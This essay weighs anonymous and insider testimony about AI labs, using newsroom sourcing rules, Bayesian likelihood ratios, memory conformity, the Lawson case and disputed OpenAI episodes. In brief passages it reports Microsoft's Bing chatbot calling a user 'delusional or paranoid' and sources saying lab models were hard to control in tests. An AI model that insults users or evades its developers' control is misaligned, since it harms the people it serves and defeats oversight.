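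Readers also can't tell whether a newsroom followed its own rules. Adweek's *A Few WaPo News Notes* reports that Andrew Alexander, then the Washington Post's ombudsman, wrote that some of the paper's standards on anonymous sources were "routinely ignored". iMediaEthics' *Leaked memo from NY Times reminds staff of anonymous source policy* reports that the New York Times' standards editor made "occasional spot checks" to see whether an editor knew the source's identity.

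### What "familiar with the matter" means

WBEZ's *According To Anonymous Sources…* points out that the phrase "a source familiar with the matter" gives no details about how the source became familiar with it. If the newsroom has rules like those of the Associated Press, readers can take the phrase to mean that a reporter and an editor believed the source was in a position to know. They can't infer from it that the source attended the meeting, works for the company or has no stake in the story.

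Reporters can often describe an anonymous source more precisely without exposing them. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* suggests wording such as "a person who read the board meeting minutes". The Associated Press forbids its reporters to cite only "a source", and Reuters forbids "sources" when there is only one. "Sources" in a Reuters story should therefore mean at least two people, though they may not have learned of the matter separately.

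| Description of the source | What readers learn | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A source | Almost nothing | Access, employer and motive |
| People familiar with the matter | More than one person, whom the reporter thinks well informed | Whether they were present, and whether one told the other |
| A senior official directly involved in the discussions | Rank and first-hand access | Which side the official took |
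| A person who read the board minutes | The document behind the claim | Whether the minutes are complete, and why the person talked |

### Staff fears about unreleased models

Two Axios stories on consecutive days in November 2026 relied heavily on such phrases. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported alarm inside both companies about their unreleased models. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described a belief at Anthropic that humanity should hand some decisions to AI.

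In the first story, Mills wrote that the unreleased models were so powerful that "many employees no longer believe they can be safely released". She attributed this to "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates". With that many sources, she is very unlikely to have mistaken one person's worry for a debate. Public statements, including the "pacing the frontier" petition, also support her account. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead had written on X that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

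In their replies, the companies did not dispute that staff were worried. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

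The sourcing is good evidence that some staff at the two companies held this fear, but it gives little support to the word "many". People familiar with a debate may not hold the view they describe, and some of Mills's sources were outside the two companies. Even if 25 employees had each told her they personally thought the models unsafe to release, they would be one in 400 of a combined staff of, say, 10,000. The true share could be far higher, but a reporter can't estimate it from the people who agree to talk. A confidential staff survey could provide an estimate.

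The claim also changed as others repeated it. Axios's headline described the models as "too powerful to ever release", which goes further than doubting that they can be released safely now. A day later, Mills attributed the "ever" version to "certain employees" instead of many. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, wrote that the models had prompted "questions among employees" about releasing some systems at all. Readers who saw different versions could form quite different ideas of how many people held each view.

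The story also did not establish what either company had decided. The sources described arguments over whether to reserve future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. They also said that models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Logs could confirm that, and knowing whether any of the sources had run the tests would help a great deal. Some employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, which is a prediction about other people's motives. More anonymous sources would show that the fear was common, but not that it was correct.

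### A "common view" at Anthropic

The second story had weaker sourcing. Mills began by describing "a common view inside Anthropic" that people should let superintelligent AI make some decisions for them. Further down, she reported a consensus "among some employees" that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. She attributed this to "people familiar with internal discussions", without saying how many there were or whether they worked at Anthropic. Five employees who agree could count as a consensus among some employees, but that would not make their view common in a large company.

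The wording also combines a prediction with a recommendation. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that this was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles" but added that people don't always think it is good. In a story like this, an employee who expects a handover and dreads it could easily be counted as a supporter. Ball gave his name, so readers can see that he works for a competitor and was describing a wider group than Anthropic's staff.

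According to Castro, Amodei responded on X that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was "absurd to suggest that I do". His denial concerns his own beliefs and is compatible with some of his employees favouring a handover, as the anonymous sources had described. The language of free will came from Axios's headline and from critics Mills paraphrased, not from her description of what the employees thought.

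Mills's claims about Amodei himself did not depend on anonymous sources. She quoted public remarks that anyone can look up and read in context, including his comment in a February interview that, where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. She also included his view that people would want to stay in charge in many cases. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei's reply distinguished between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and automating tasks such as driving, where he thinks more autonomy could save lives. That distinction would explain the February remark fairly well, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks on the topic. Castro reports that he pointed instead to essays and interviews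 in which he had supported democratic oversight.

Mills also cited a product slide, disclosed in litigation, that had described Anthropic's vision several years earlier as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide is a record from the time, but its value as evidence depends on who wrote it, for whom, and how seriously they meant it. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Neither the slide nor the unnamed sources show that Anthropic had adopted a handover as policy.

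Axios stood by the story. Its spokesperson told Newsweek that Mills was "one of the best in the business", that the report "speaks for itself" and that it covered Anthropic's response at length. This amounts to what the Prindle Institute calls "vouching", in which a publication offers its own reliability in place of the source's. Mills may well have had excellent sources, but readers can't tell whether there were three or thirty, or whether any worked for one of the rivals who criticised the idea in the same article.

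### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without punishment. Seven signed by name and six anonymously. All four signers then working at OpenAI withheld their names, and the only current employee to sign openly worked at Google DeepMind. This pattern fits the letter's statement that some signers feared retaliation, but four people are too few to prove much about OpenAI.

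Anonymity did little to weaken the letter because the letter contained few facts that readers would need to check. The signers wrote that AI companies had substantial non-public information about risks, weak obligations to share it and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They did not describe a particular model, meeting or decision. Readers can judge the argument for better protection without knowing who made it. The anonymous signatures are evidence that a few people inside OpenAI agreed, but readers have to trust that the named signers knew who those people were.

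Platformer warned the same day that anyone looking for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed. The only specific complaint it found in the accompanying New York Times article came from Kokotajlo, who gave his name. He told the paper that, in the view of some staff, Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. The company denied this at the time. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

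Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements could explain the lack of detail. A signer who gave details in a public letter would have openly broken such an agreement, whereas a confidential source can give them to a reporter and hope that nobody traces the leak. AIWI found the concerns in its 16 anonymous cases "if anything, more operationally specific" than those in its six named ones. The comparison is loose, because journalists chose to publish those 16 and presumably preferred detailed stories. It still suggests that anonymity can make an account more precise, if the source uses it to give details rather than opinions.

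### Between a name and no name

The letter asked companies for a "verifiably anonymous process" through which staff could take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Employees using it would want proof that nobody could trace them, but readers of a published account need proof that the speaker held the job and had the access they claim.

A third party whom both sides trust, such as a lawyer or a university archive, could check an anonymous source's identity, employment dates and shareholdings, and look for evidence that the source attended the meeting in question. The verifier would then publish what it had confirmed and withhold the source's name. An editor at a careful newspaper already does some of this work but, unlike a separate verifier, also wants a story.

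The verifier could also give each source a lasting pseudonym to be used across publications. Readers could then see when two articles relied on the same person and check how that person's earlier claims had turned out. The main difficulty is that every confirmed detail makes the source easier to identify. If six people attended a meeting, confirming that the source was there leaves the company with six suspects. The verifier's list of names is also a target for hackers and lawyers. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative warns journalists that a court may order them to reveal a source, and a verifier would need legal advice on the same risk before promising anything.

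A source's name can also be sealed until a set date. Woodward had promised to keep Felt's identity secret until Felt died, but Felt came forward in 2005, more than thirty years after Watergate. Historians could then consider what he had been in a position to know, and whether his disappointment at not becoming director of the FBI had influenced him. A lab employee might choose a date after their shares have vested and they have left the industry. Knowing that the name will come out gives a source some reason to be careful. But by the time it does, colleagues who could have corrected the account may have forgotten the events. The source should therefore deposit any notes and messages at the start, along with a statement of how they know each thing they claim.

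## How much should one account, or several that agree, change a belief?

A reader who has considered a source's memory, motives and access still has to decide how far to believe the account. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate this, but it needs figures that nobody has measured for insiders at AI labs, so its answers are only as reliable as the guesses used instead. The rule is still useful for finding out which guesses matter most, and it has some surprising results, such as that ten witnesses who agree can be weaker evidence than three.

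### The odds form of Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, describes how new evidence should change a probability. It is simplest when written in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20 percent probability means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The rule is:

odds after hearing the account = odds before hearing it × likelihood ratio

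Suppose again that an employee tells a reporter that the imaginary lab cut testing from eight weeks to nine days. The prior odds, which are the odds before hearing the account, should reflect everything else the reporter knows, such as how often labs shorten tests and whether this one had already announced a launch date. If they also reflected the employee's story, the reporter would count it twice.

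The likelihood ratio is how probable the account is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. If an employee like this one would make the accusation 80 percent of the time when the lab had cut testing and 20 percent of the time when it hadn't, the ratio is 4. A reporter who started at 20 percent, or odds of 0.25, multiplies those odds by 4 and gets odds of 1, which is a probability of 50 percent (the odds divided by one plus the odds). If the reporter had started at 2 percent, the same accusation would raise the probability only to about 8 percent.

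Schum (2005), in *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence*, gives the example of a man who owned the revolver used in a shooting. If that fact is five times as likely when he fired the shot as when he didn't, the likelihood ratio is 5. Schum writes that this entitles a juror to increase their prior belief by a factor of five. That is correct only if "belief" means odds, because multiplying a probability of 30 percent by five would give an impossible 150 percent. For a juror who thought the man 30 percent likely to be guilty, the odds rise from 30 to 70 to 150 to 70, which is a probability of about 68 percent.

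People tend to think about the numerator of the likelihood ratio and forget the denominator. Schum took an interest in experiments in which people listen for a faint signal and some trials contain only noise. Researchers record how often a listener reports a signal when there is one (the hit rate) and when there isn't (the false-positive rate). The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-positive rate. A safety researcher who condemns every launch as reckless has a hit rate and a false-positive rate of 100%, so the ratio is 1, and the next condemnation should not change anyone's belief about whether that launch is reckless.

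### Access, accuracy and honesty

Schum separates a witness's competence, meaning whether the person could observe and understand the event, from the witness's credibility. Someone who attended every board meeting, for example, can still lie about what happened. Schum had read intelligence documents that treated sources as believable because they had good access, and he called this "an open invitation to inferential miscarriage".

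Schum then divides credibility into three attributes. Veracity is whether witnesses believe what they say. Objectivity is whether they formed the belief from what they observed rather than from what they expected or wanted. Observational sensitivity is how well they could see or hear at the time. He derived these from a traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief, then checked them against the questions that lawyers ask to attack or support a witness. He found 24 such questions in more than fifty legal treatises, and each question concerned at least one attribute.

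For lab insiders, objectivity and observational sensitivity can usually be treated together as accuracy, so the three things to assess are access, accuracy and honesty. The table starts with an employee who saw the testing schedule and would describe it correctly 90 percent of the time, then introduces one doubt at a time.

| Doubt about the employee | Makes the claim if it is true | Makes the claim if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
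|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary error | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Accuracy is 80 percent instead of 90 | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| A 10 percent chance that they would make the charge whatever had happened | 91% | 19% | 4.8 |
| An even chance that they know only a rumour, which is no more likely to be true than false | 70% | 30% | 2.3 |

A small chance that the employee is dishonest makes the charge much weaker evidence. It hardly affects how often the employee makes the charge when it is true, because a malicious person makes true accusations too, but it nearly doubles how often they make it when it is false. Even if the employee's memory were perfect, a 10 percent chance that they would make the charge whether or not it was true would cap the likelihood ratio at 10.

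In this example, doubt about whether the employee had access to the schedule weakens the testimony most, and a phrase such as "people familiar with the matter" doesn't resolve it. This doubt is also the easiest to remove. If a reporter can establish that the employee saw the schedule, the ratio rises from 2.3 to 9. Resolving doubts about the employee's memory through questioning, however thorough, is unlikely to raise it as much.

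Schum acknowledges that his scheme can be divided further. He calls beliefs "supple or elastic", so a witness may now believe something different from what they believed just after the event. One of the few ways to detect such a change is to find an earlier statement that conflicts with the present one.

### Accounts that pass through several people

When an account is second-hand, Schum's questions apply to everyone who passed it on. If a story reaches the reporter through three people, each person's access, accuracy and honesty is open to doubt. In *Knowledge, probability, and credibility* (1989), Schum had already described judging even a single witness as a cascade of inferences.

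Suppose each person in the chain is right 90 percent of the time and an error turns "yes" into "no" or the reverse. A first-hand account then has a ratio of 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. With two people, the final version is right if both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or if the second person's error undoes the first's (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). It is right 82 percent of the time, so the ratio is 0.82 divided by 0.18, or about 4.6. A third person lowers the accuracy to 75.6 percent and the ratio to about 3.1.

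Under these assumptions, a claim that has passed through three people, as the Y Combinator story did through Lightcap, Murati and Sutskever, has about a third of the force of a first-hand one. This probably overstates the force of hearsay, because in real conversations a second misunderstanding rarely corrects the first. People also repeat striking stories more than dull ones, so a false but dramatic claim may reach more people than its correction.

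A chain is also no more reliable than its least reliable member. If one of the three is right only 60 percent of the time, the ratio for the whole chain can't exceed 1.5, however careful the others are. So a reporter learns more by reaching the person who started the story than by finding another colleague who has heard it.

### When witnesses agree

Two accounts are independent if, given the truth, an error in one does not make the same error in the other more likely. The likelihood ratios of independent accounts multiply. If three employees give independent accounts with a ratio of 4 each, the joint ratio is 64, which raises a 20 percent belief to about 94 percent. If all three are repeating what one colleague told them, the joint ratio is still 4, which raises the belief to only 50 percent.

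Usually the reader doesn't know whether the accounts share a source. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that they do, and that witnesses (or the shared source, if there is one) report a true event 80 percent of the time and a false one 20 percent of the time. The probability of three matching accounts is then:

- if the event happened, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8³, or about 0.598
- if it didn't happen, 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2³, or about 0.066

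The joint ratio is about 9, down from 64. Three independent people would all make the same mistake less than 1 percent of the time, so when all three agree on something false, they nearly always share a source. Even a small chance of a shared source therefore lowers the ratio sharply.

| Witnesses who agree | Chance that they share one source | Joint ratio | A 20 percent belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
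| 1 | Not applicable | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | None | 64 | 94% |
| 3 | 5% | 30 | 88% |
| 3 | 30% | 9 | 70% |
| 3 | Certain | 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 30% | 5 | 57% |

In the last row, ten witnesses who agree are no better than three, because perfect agreement among that many people suggests a shared source. Ten independent people who each report a true event 80 percent of the time would all report it only 11 percent of the time. Suppose a shared source would have made all ten agree. If two of them contradicted the rest, the reader could rule out a shared source, and the joint ratio would be about 4,000. Perfect agreement isn't suspicious when an event is so obvious that almost everyone would notice and report it, as when all of OpenAI's employees agree that the board removed Altman.

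### Agreement on odd details

Philosophers have debated how much agreement alone can establish. In *Bayesian Epistemology*, Bovens and Hartmann examine the idea that, other things being equal, people may be more confident in a set of information the better it fits together. Their chapter *Testimony* (2003) examines what they call "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which agreement among several independent witnesses makes an unlikely claim more credible than it would have made a likely one.

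Suppose managers at the imaginary lab told staff to ignore one of 100 test runs, and a reporter separately asks two employees which run it was. Each employee has an even chance of knowing, and one who doesn't know picks a number at random. If one employee names run 73, the probability that it's the right run rises from 1 percent to about 50 percent. If both name it, the probability rises to 99 percent.

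If the reporter instead asks only whether the run was in the first 50 or the last 50, one answer raises the probability from 50 to 75 percent, and a matching second answer raises it to 90 percent. The claim about run 73 started out much less likely than this one but ended up more credible, because two people who are guessing will agree on a half of the series half the time but will almost never choose the same run out of 100.

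This only works if wrong answers are random. If employees had all heard a rumour that it was run 73, two with no direct knowledge would both name it. An exact match on an odd detail is therefore very strong evidence if the witnesses have had no contact and heard no common rumour, but close to worthless otherwise.

Agreement between independent witnesses who know nothing about a claim doesn't make it more probable. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, discusses proofs by Huemer, Olsson, and Bovens and Hartmann that, under certain conditions, the fit between reports cannot raise a claim's probability. The basic reason is that if each account has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the accounts are independent, their joint ratio is also 1, however many there are.

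*Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* challenges the assumption of independence. It describes a case in which one witness's report adds nothing if a second witness doesn't support it, but the two reports together raise the probability. Similarly, an employee's story about a meeting at a lab may be worth a lot if a colleague who was there supports it, and very little if the colleague doesn't. A reporter with one good source should therefore find out what the other people present say, including those reluctant to talk.

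### The people who come forward

The calculations so far have treated the witness as someone the reporter happened to ask. Most insiders instead decide for themselves whether to contact a reporter, and those who do may be unusual.

Suppose a lab has 500 staff and did not cut its testing, but each employee has a 0.2 percent chance of wrongly telling a reporter that it did, perhaps because of a misread calendar or a grudge. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.998^500, or about 63 percent. At a lab with 5,000 such employees, it would be almost certain.

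How the reporter found the employee changes the likelihood ratio a great deal. Suppose each of a lab's 500 employees has a 0.02 probability of saying the lab cut testing if it did, and a 0.002 probability of saying so if it didn't. If the reporter picked an employee at random and that employee made the claim, the ratio is 0.02 divided by 0.002, or 10. If the employees act independently, the probability that at least one would make the claim falsely is about 0.63. So if the reporter knows only that somebody at the lab made the claim, the ratio is at most 1 divided by 0.63, or about 1.6.

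More sources strengthen the evidence if their errors are independent. In that case, the chance that at least two of the 500 would wrongly make this claim is about 26 percent, and the chance that at least three would is about 8 percent.

Confirming that the source had access helps even more, because it reduces the number of people who could have supplied the story. If only a dozen employees saw the testing schedule and the reporter confirms that the source was one of them, the chance of a false report from that group is about 2 percent. This check doesn't strengthen a vague claim that testing was "rushed", because any of the 500 could have made it.

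Witnesses who fear dismissal or have signed confidentiality agreements may also withhold true accounts, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Editors can skew the evidence further by publishing the most dramatic account of a meeting and leaving out people who remembered it as uneventful. Readers could judge a story much better if reporters stated how many people they approached and how many of those declined to talk, did not know or disagreed.

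### Collusion, memory conformity and common sources

Witnesses who are not independent may have agreed on a story (collusion), unintentionally absorbed each other's versions (memory conformity) or taken their information from the same person or document (a common source). Collusion counts against the rest of what the witnesses say, because people who collude are willing to mislead, at least about how they came to agree. Witnesses affected by memory conformity or a common source may still be honest.

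| Cause of agreement | Possible signs | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | The same unusual wording; firm agreement on the disputed point but blanks or conflicts on incidental ones | Messages between the witnesses before they spoke |
| Memory conformity | A detail that first appears after the witnesses talked; a detail one of them could not have observed | Each witness's earliest statement |
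| Common source | Nobody can explain how they know except through the same colleague, memo or article | The original person or document |

None of these shows that the claim is false. Two colleagues may rehearse a true story because they are nervous about talking to a lawyer. Their agreement then adds no evidence, and an investigator has to rely on whatever else supports the claim.

In the best-known experiment on memory conformity (Gabbert, Memon and Allan, *Memory conformity*, 2003), pairs of people watched videos of the same crime, but each person's video contained some items that their partner's did not. Some pairs then discussed the crime, while others were not allowed to, and each person took a memory test alone. Of those who had discussed the crime, 71 percent reported items that they had only heard about from their partner. Participants aged 60 to 80 were no more prone to this than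 those aged 18 to 30.

The items did appear in the partner's video, but these participants were wrong about having seen them. An investigator who interviewed both members of a pair would have heard two eyewitness accounts of something only one of them had seen. A witness may adopt a partner's version to avoid a disagreement, because the partner seems to have had a better view, or because the witness has come to remember it. Asking people in private may remove the first reason but not the other two.

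The 71 percent is not an estimate of how often lab employees borrow memories, because the participants discussed a brief event they had just watched and had no stake in. Colleagues at a lab may know each other's biases and argue about what happened, which could correct some errors. But they may also discuss a crisis for months, as OpenAI's staff presumably did about November 2023, which would give them many more chances to absorb what others say.

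A shared source is harder for readers to spot when several reporters use it. In 2003, three BBC journalists broadcast similar criticisms of the British government's dossier on Iraqi weapons. The Independent reported that one of them, Susan Watts, described her source as "a senior official involved with the process" of compiling the dossier. The Hutton inquiry later established that all three had spoken to the same government scientist, David Kelly. Their reports are good evidence of what Kelly was saying, but they count as only one source on whether he was right.

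Shared errors are the most useful sign that accounts are not independent. Suppose two former employees describe a meeting that a calendar places on a Monday, and each would get the day right 90 percent of the time. Both will say "Monday" 81 percent of the time if they are independent and 90 percent of the time if one has copied the other, so a shared correct answer is only weak evidence of copying. If mistakes are spread evenly over the other four working days, independent witnesses will name the same wrong day only about 0.25 percent of the time. If one has copied the other, they will do so 10 percent of the time, which makes the shared mistake 40 times as likely.

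A shared mistake suggests borrowing only if people would be unlikely to make it independently. If the lab normally held such meetings on Tuesdays, two people with no contact could both misremember the date of one that was held on another day. A misspelled name or a wrong figure that also appears in an old news article is better evidence of borrowing.

### Nigel Lawson's briefing

In a British political row in 1988, one side treated reporters' agreement as proof and the other treated it as a sign of collusion. On Friday 4 November, Nigel Lawson, then Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister), gave an off-the-record briefing to political reporters from the Sunday newspapers. That weekend they reported that he was considering means-testing benefits that all pensioners received, so that only those with lower incomes would get them.

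Lawson answered in Parliament on the Monday. According to Hansard (1988), the official record of debates, he said the only change under discussion was extra help for poorer pensioners. He said the reporters had misunderstood him and produced "a farrago of invention". He also claimed that "they went behind afterwards", decided they did not have a good enough story and came up with this one.

Opposition MPs pointed to the number of reporters who contradicted Lawson. Alan Beith asked how Lawson, a former journalist, had managed to mislead so many of them at once. David Winnick asked whether people were supposed to believe Lawson over all the Sunday newspapers. The next day, according to Hansard's *Chancellor of the Exchequer statement*, Winnick quoted Robert Harris, political editor of The Observer, as saying that "ten people got exactly the same impression from the briefing".

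A recording could have settled what Lawson said. Frank Dobson, another opposition MP, told the House that the Treasury had taped the briefing. Two days later Lawson replied in writing that no tape recording or transcript existed, according to Hansard for 10 November. Gordon Brown, the future prime minister, then complained that Lawson had refused to let anyone apply voice-enhancement techniques to the tape. His complaint implies that a tape existed, even if the briefing was inaudible on it.

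In *The Chancellor's memory*, the psychologists Edwards and Potter (1992) used the Lawson case to question how researchers treat people's accounts of the past. They were partly criticizing Neisser's study of John Dean, in which Dean's testimony could be compared with tapes. In the Lawson case, according to Brown and Reavey (2015) in *Dilemmas of memory*, there was apparently no way to establish a "bottom line" account of what had happened. Edwards and Potter therefore studied how people used claims about the truth in the argument itself.

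Potter, Edwards and Wetherell describe in *A Model of Discourse in Action* how people construct accounts to undermine rival versions, and discount other people's accounts by pointing to what those people stand to gain. Here, the MPs presented the stories as ten separate observations that matched, while Lawson presented them as a joint decision motivated by the wish for a better story. An eleventh matching report could not have settled the dispute, because the MPs would have seen it as further proof and Lawson would have seen its reporter as another member of the group.

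This is a good description of the argument, but it doesn't help anyone decide whom to believe. Brown and Reavey, who admire much of the original paper, criticise its approach for setting aside people's actual experience. A historian of the episode still needs a view on what Lawson said, and comparing how likely the matching stories were under each explanation helps in forming one.

If Lawson had plainly described a plan for means tests, ten reporters with notebooks would very probably all have reported it. If he had said nothing like it, ten competitors would have had to agree on an invention, though any of them could have had an exclusive by exposing the rest. That is much less likely, and Lawson gave the House no evidence for it. But if he had spoken loosely, reporters who all followed the same politics could easily have drawn the same wrong conclusion from his words, which would have been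 the common source of their error. Reporters who compared notes afterwards could also have settled on one reading through ordinary memory conformity, without inventing anything.

The agreement is therefore strong evidence that the stories weren't invented, but weak evidence about Lawson's intentions. Harris used the word "impression", and the stories would have matched whether Lawson had such a plan or only sounded as if he did.

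Specific remarks could be better evidence of the plan than the number of reporters. According to Hansard for 14 November, Brown said Lawson had accepted that his proposals would require educating his own backbenchers. Brown also said Lawson had suggested that reporters look at a list of benefits the government had not pledged to protect. A minister who intended only to give poor pensioners more money would have had little reason to say either thing. If the reporters' notes from the Friday contain those remarks, the notes support the means-test explanation much more strongly than another matching headline would.

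Brown also cited a second Treasury briefing, on the Saturday, as "independent corroboration". It would be independent of any misunderstanding on the Friday if the official who gave it had learned of the plan some other way and reporters had not prompted the answer. Brown did not describe the briefing in enough detail to establish either point.

The story had spread further by Monday. *Press Digest* (1988), a Downing Street summary of that day's newspapers, lists coverage in the Star, the Sun, the Mirror and Today. Dobson says the Friday briefing was for reporters from the Sunday papers, so it would be a mistake to count these four papers as additional witnesses to what Lawson said there.

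### Where invented numbers mislead

The reliability figures for the imaginary lab's employees are made up, and many of the disputed decisions at real labs happened only once, so there are no frequencies to calculate. Schum makes the same point about Nicola Sacco, whom an American jury convicted of murder in 1921. Schum had an opinion about how likely Sacco was to be guilty, but he could not replay the world a thousand times and count how often Sacco was guilty. Schum says the philosopher Mario Bunge called people who put personal judgements into Bayes' rule "charlatans".

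Bunge's objection is too strong if the numbers only show a person's assumptions, but it is persuasive when someone presents the result as a measurement. Multiplying the ratios turns small disagreements into large ones. Suppose one careful reader starts from 5 percent and gives each of three independent witnesses a likelihood ratio of 2, while another starts from 40 percent and gives each a ratio of 6. The first ends at 30 percent and the second at 99 percent, a range that a single published figure of 94 percent would hide.

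A likelihood ratio can also look precise when the claim it applies to is vague. The ratio depends on what would be true if the claim were false. If testing at the imaginary lab did not take nine days, it might have taken eleven days or the full eight weeks. An honest employee could easily confuse nine days with eleven, but probably not with eight weeks. The account is therefore weak evidence for the exact figure but strong evidence that the lab cut testing sharply, so anyone who quotes a single ratio has to choose which claim it applies to.

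Some evidence is too ambiguous to express as a ratio. Edith Thompson was hanged in London in 1923 for the murder of her husband, after jurors had read her letters to the lover who killed him. The letters mention poison and broken glass, but scholars disagree about whether she meant any of it. Schum prefers to judge them with a system devised by Glenn Shafer, which lets a person withhold support when they can't tell what the evidence means. He assigned 0.3 of the letters' support to guilt and 0.2 to innocence, and left the other 0.5 undecided. A joking Slack message about skipping safety tests might deserve similar treatment. A ratio of 1 would be a definite judgement that the message was equally likely whether or not the team skipped the tests, but there may be nobody outside the team who knows how to read it.

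Someone who gives a claim a prior probability of zero can never learn that it is true, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. A more common mistake is to base the prior on earlier articles about the lab and then multiply by the ratio for a new source. If that person was also the source for those articles, this would count the same testimony twice. Grading scales that use words or letters avoid false precision, but they rest on the same judgements and can hide the same double counting.

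The numbers are most useful for deciding what to check next. With three witnesses and a 30 percent chance of a shared source, a 20 percent belief rises to 70 percent. If the reporter finds that each witness would report a true event 90 percent of the time instead of 80, the belief rises only to 75 percent. Finding out whether the witnesses share a source would move it to 50 percent if they do and 94 percent if they don't. Other plausible figures would change these results, but across a wide range of them, the reporter would do better to ask each witness "How do you know?" than to look for more signs that the three are reliable.

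## Which other insider claims about AI labs have been confirmed, contradicted or left open?

Altman's removal is the best-documented dispute at an AI lab, but later evidence also bears on five other insider claims, all involving OpenAI. In each case, the evidence settled part of the claim and left another part open, usually what an executive knew or promised.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

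In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo complained to the New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its search engine Bing in India in 2022, before the model's release. He had heard that Microsoft went ahead without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, told the paper that the tests had not used GPT-4.

Shaw was wrong. On 8 August 2024, US Senator Warren and Congresswoman Trahan (2024) wrote to Altman that Microsoft had first denied, then admitted, testing an early version of GPT-4 in India before safety approval. They asked what OpenAI had changed since that admission.

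Later articles give a different date for that admission. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reports that Microsoft confirmed the test after the New Yorker published its investigation of Altman in April 2026. But Warren and Trahan had cited the admission 20 months earlier, on 8 August 2024. The New York Times article came out on 4 June 2024, so Microsoft stood by its false denial for about two months at most, not the almost two years that Madhyamam's report implies.

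Users in India had complained in public long before this. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* and Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* date the complaints to November 2022. Fortune (2023) quotes an exchange in which a user named Gupta suggested sharing screenshots of the chatbot's behaviour. It replied that this was "a futile and desperate attempt" and that Gupta was "either delusional or paranoid". The posts are good evidence that Microsoft was testing a badly behaved chatbot by then, but they don't establish which model it used, because users saw only its replies.

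When reporters asked about India in early 2023, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may have been accurate about 2020, but it didn't cover which model the feature used two years later. Microsoft has also written that the joint board's review process dates from 2021 and that GPT-4 went through it. That could also be true if the review came after the India test and before the worldwide launch.

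Shaw's denial was false even though it was specific and easy to disprove. He may have believed it, because a colleague who looked up how the tests began would have found that they started with an older model. Kokotajlo's account was also second-hand, but it was right.

It is harder to establish what OpenAI's leaders knew about the India test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's biography, says that Altman did not tell the board about it. It also says that in winter 2022 he told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. According to Madhyamam, McCauley heard about the India test informally, after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. But Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that its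 leaders did not know of it at the time. If OpenAI gave that advice, somebody there knew at least that Microsoft was considering the test, but Altman was not concealing it at the meeting if he didn't know about it. Dated messages between the two companies could show who knew and when. Altman disputed at trial that he had been dishonest, though the coverage of his testimony doesn't mention India.

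The India test is separate from the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo in Sutskever's memo, which concerned a later model. That dispute came up again at Musk's trial when his side called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofits. The Mendocino Voice reports that, in Schizer's opinion, a board could not accept a chief executive who released the model without a safety review and misled others about whether it needed one. Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume that Altman did this, so his opinion is not evidence that it happened.

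### The Q* letter

In the week Altman returned to OpenAI, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board before his removal to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Its sources, two unnamed people familiar with the matter, described the letter as one of several reasons for the board's decision and connected it with a project called Q*. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the staff said to have written it did not respond to its questions. OpenAI declined to comment. The Verge then quoted another unnamed person, who said that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the removal.

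The project itself was almost certainly real. A week later, Altman told The Verge that he had no particular comment on "that unfortunate leak", which suggests that there was something to leak. In July 2024 Reuters reported that Q* had become a reasoning project called Strawberry, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that September. If Buck's estimate that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months is right, it began in about November 2023. None of this supports the more dramatic claim that the project might lead to something dangerous, which was the researchers' forecast. Reuters' sources said the model could solve mathematics problems at the level of grade-school students.

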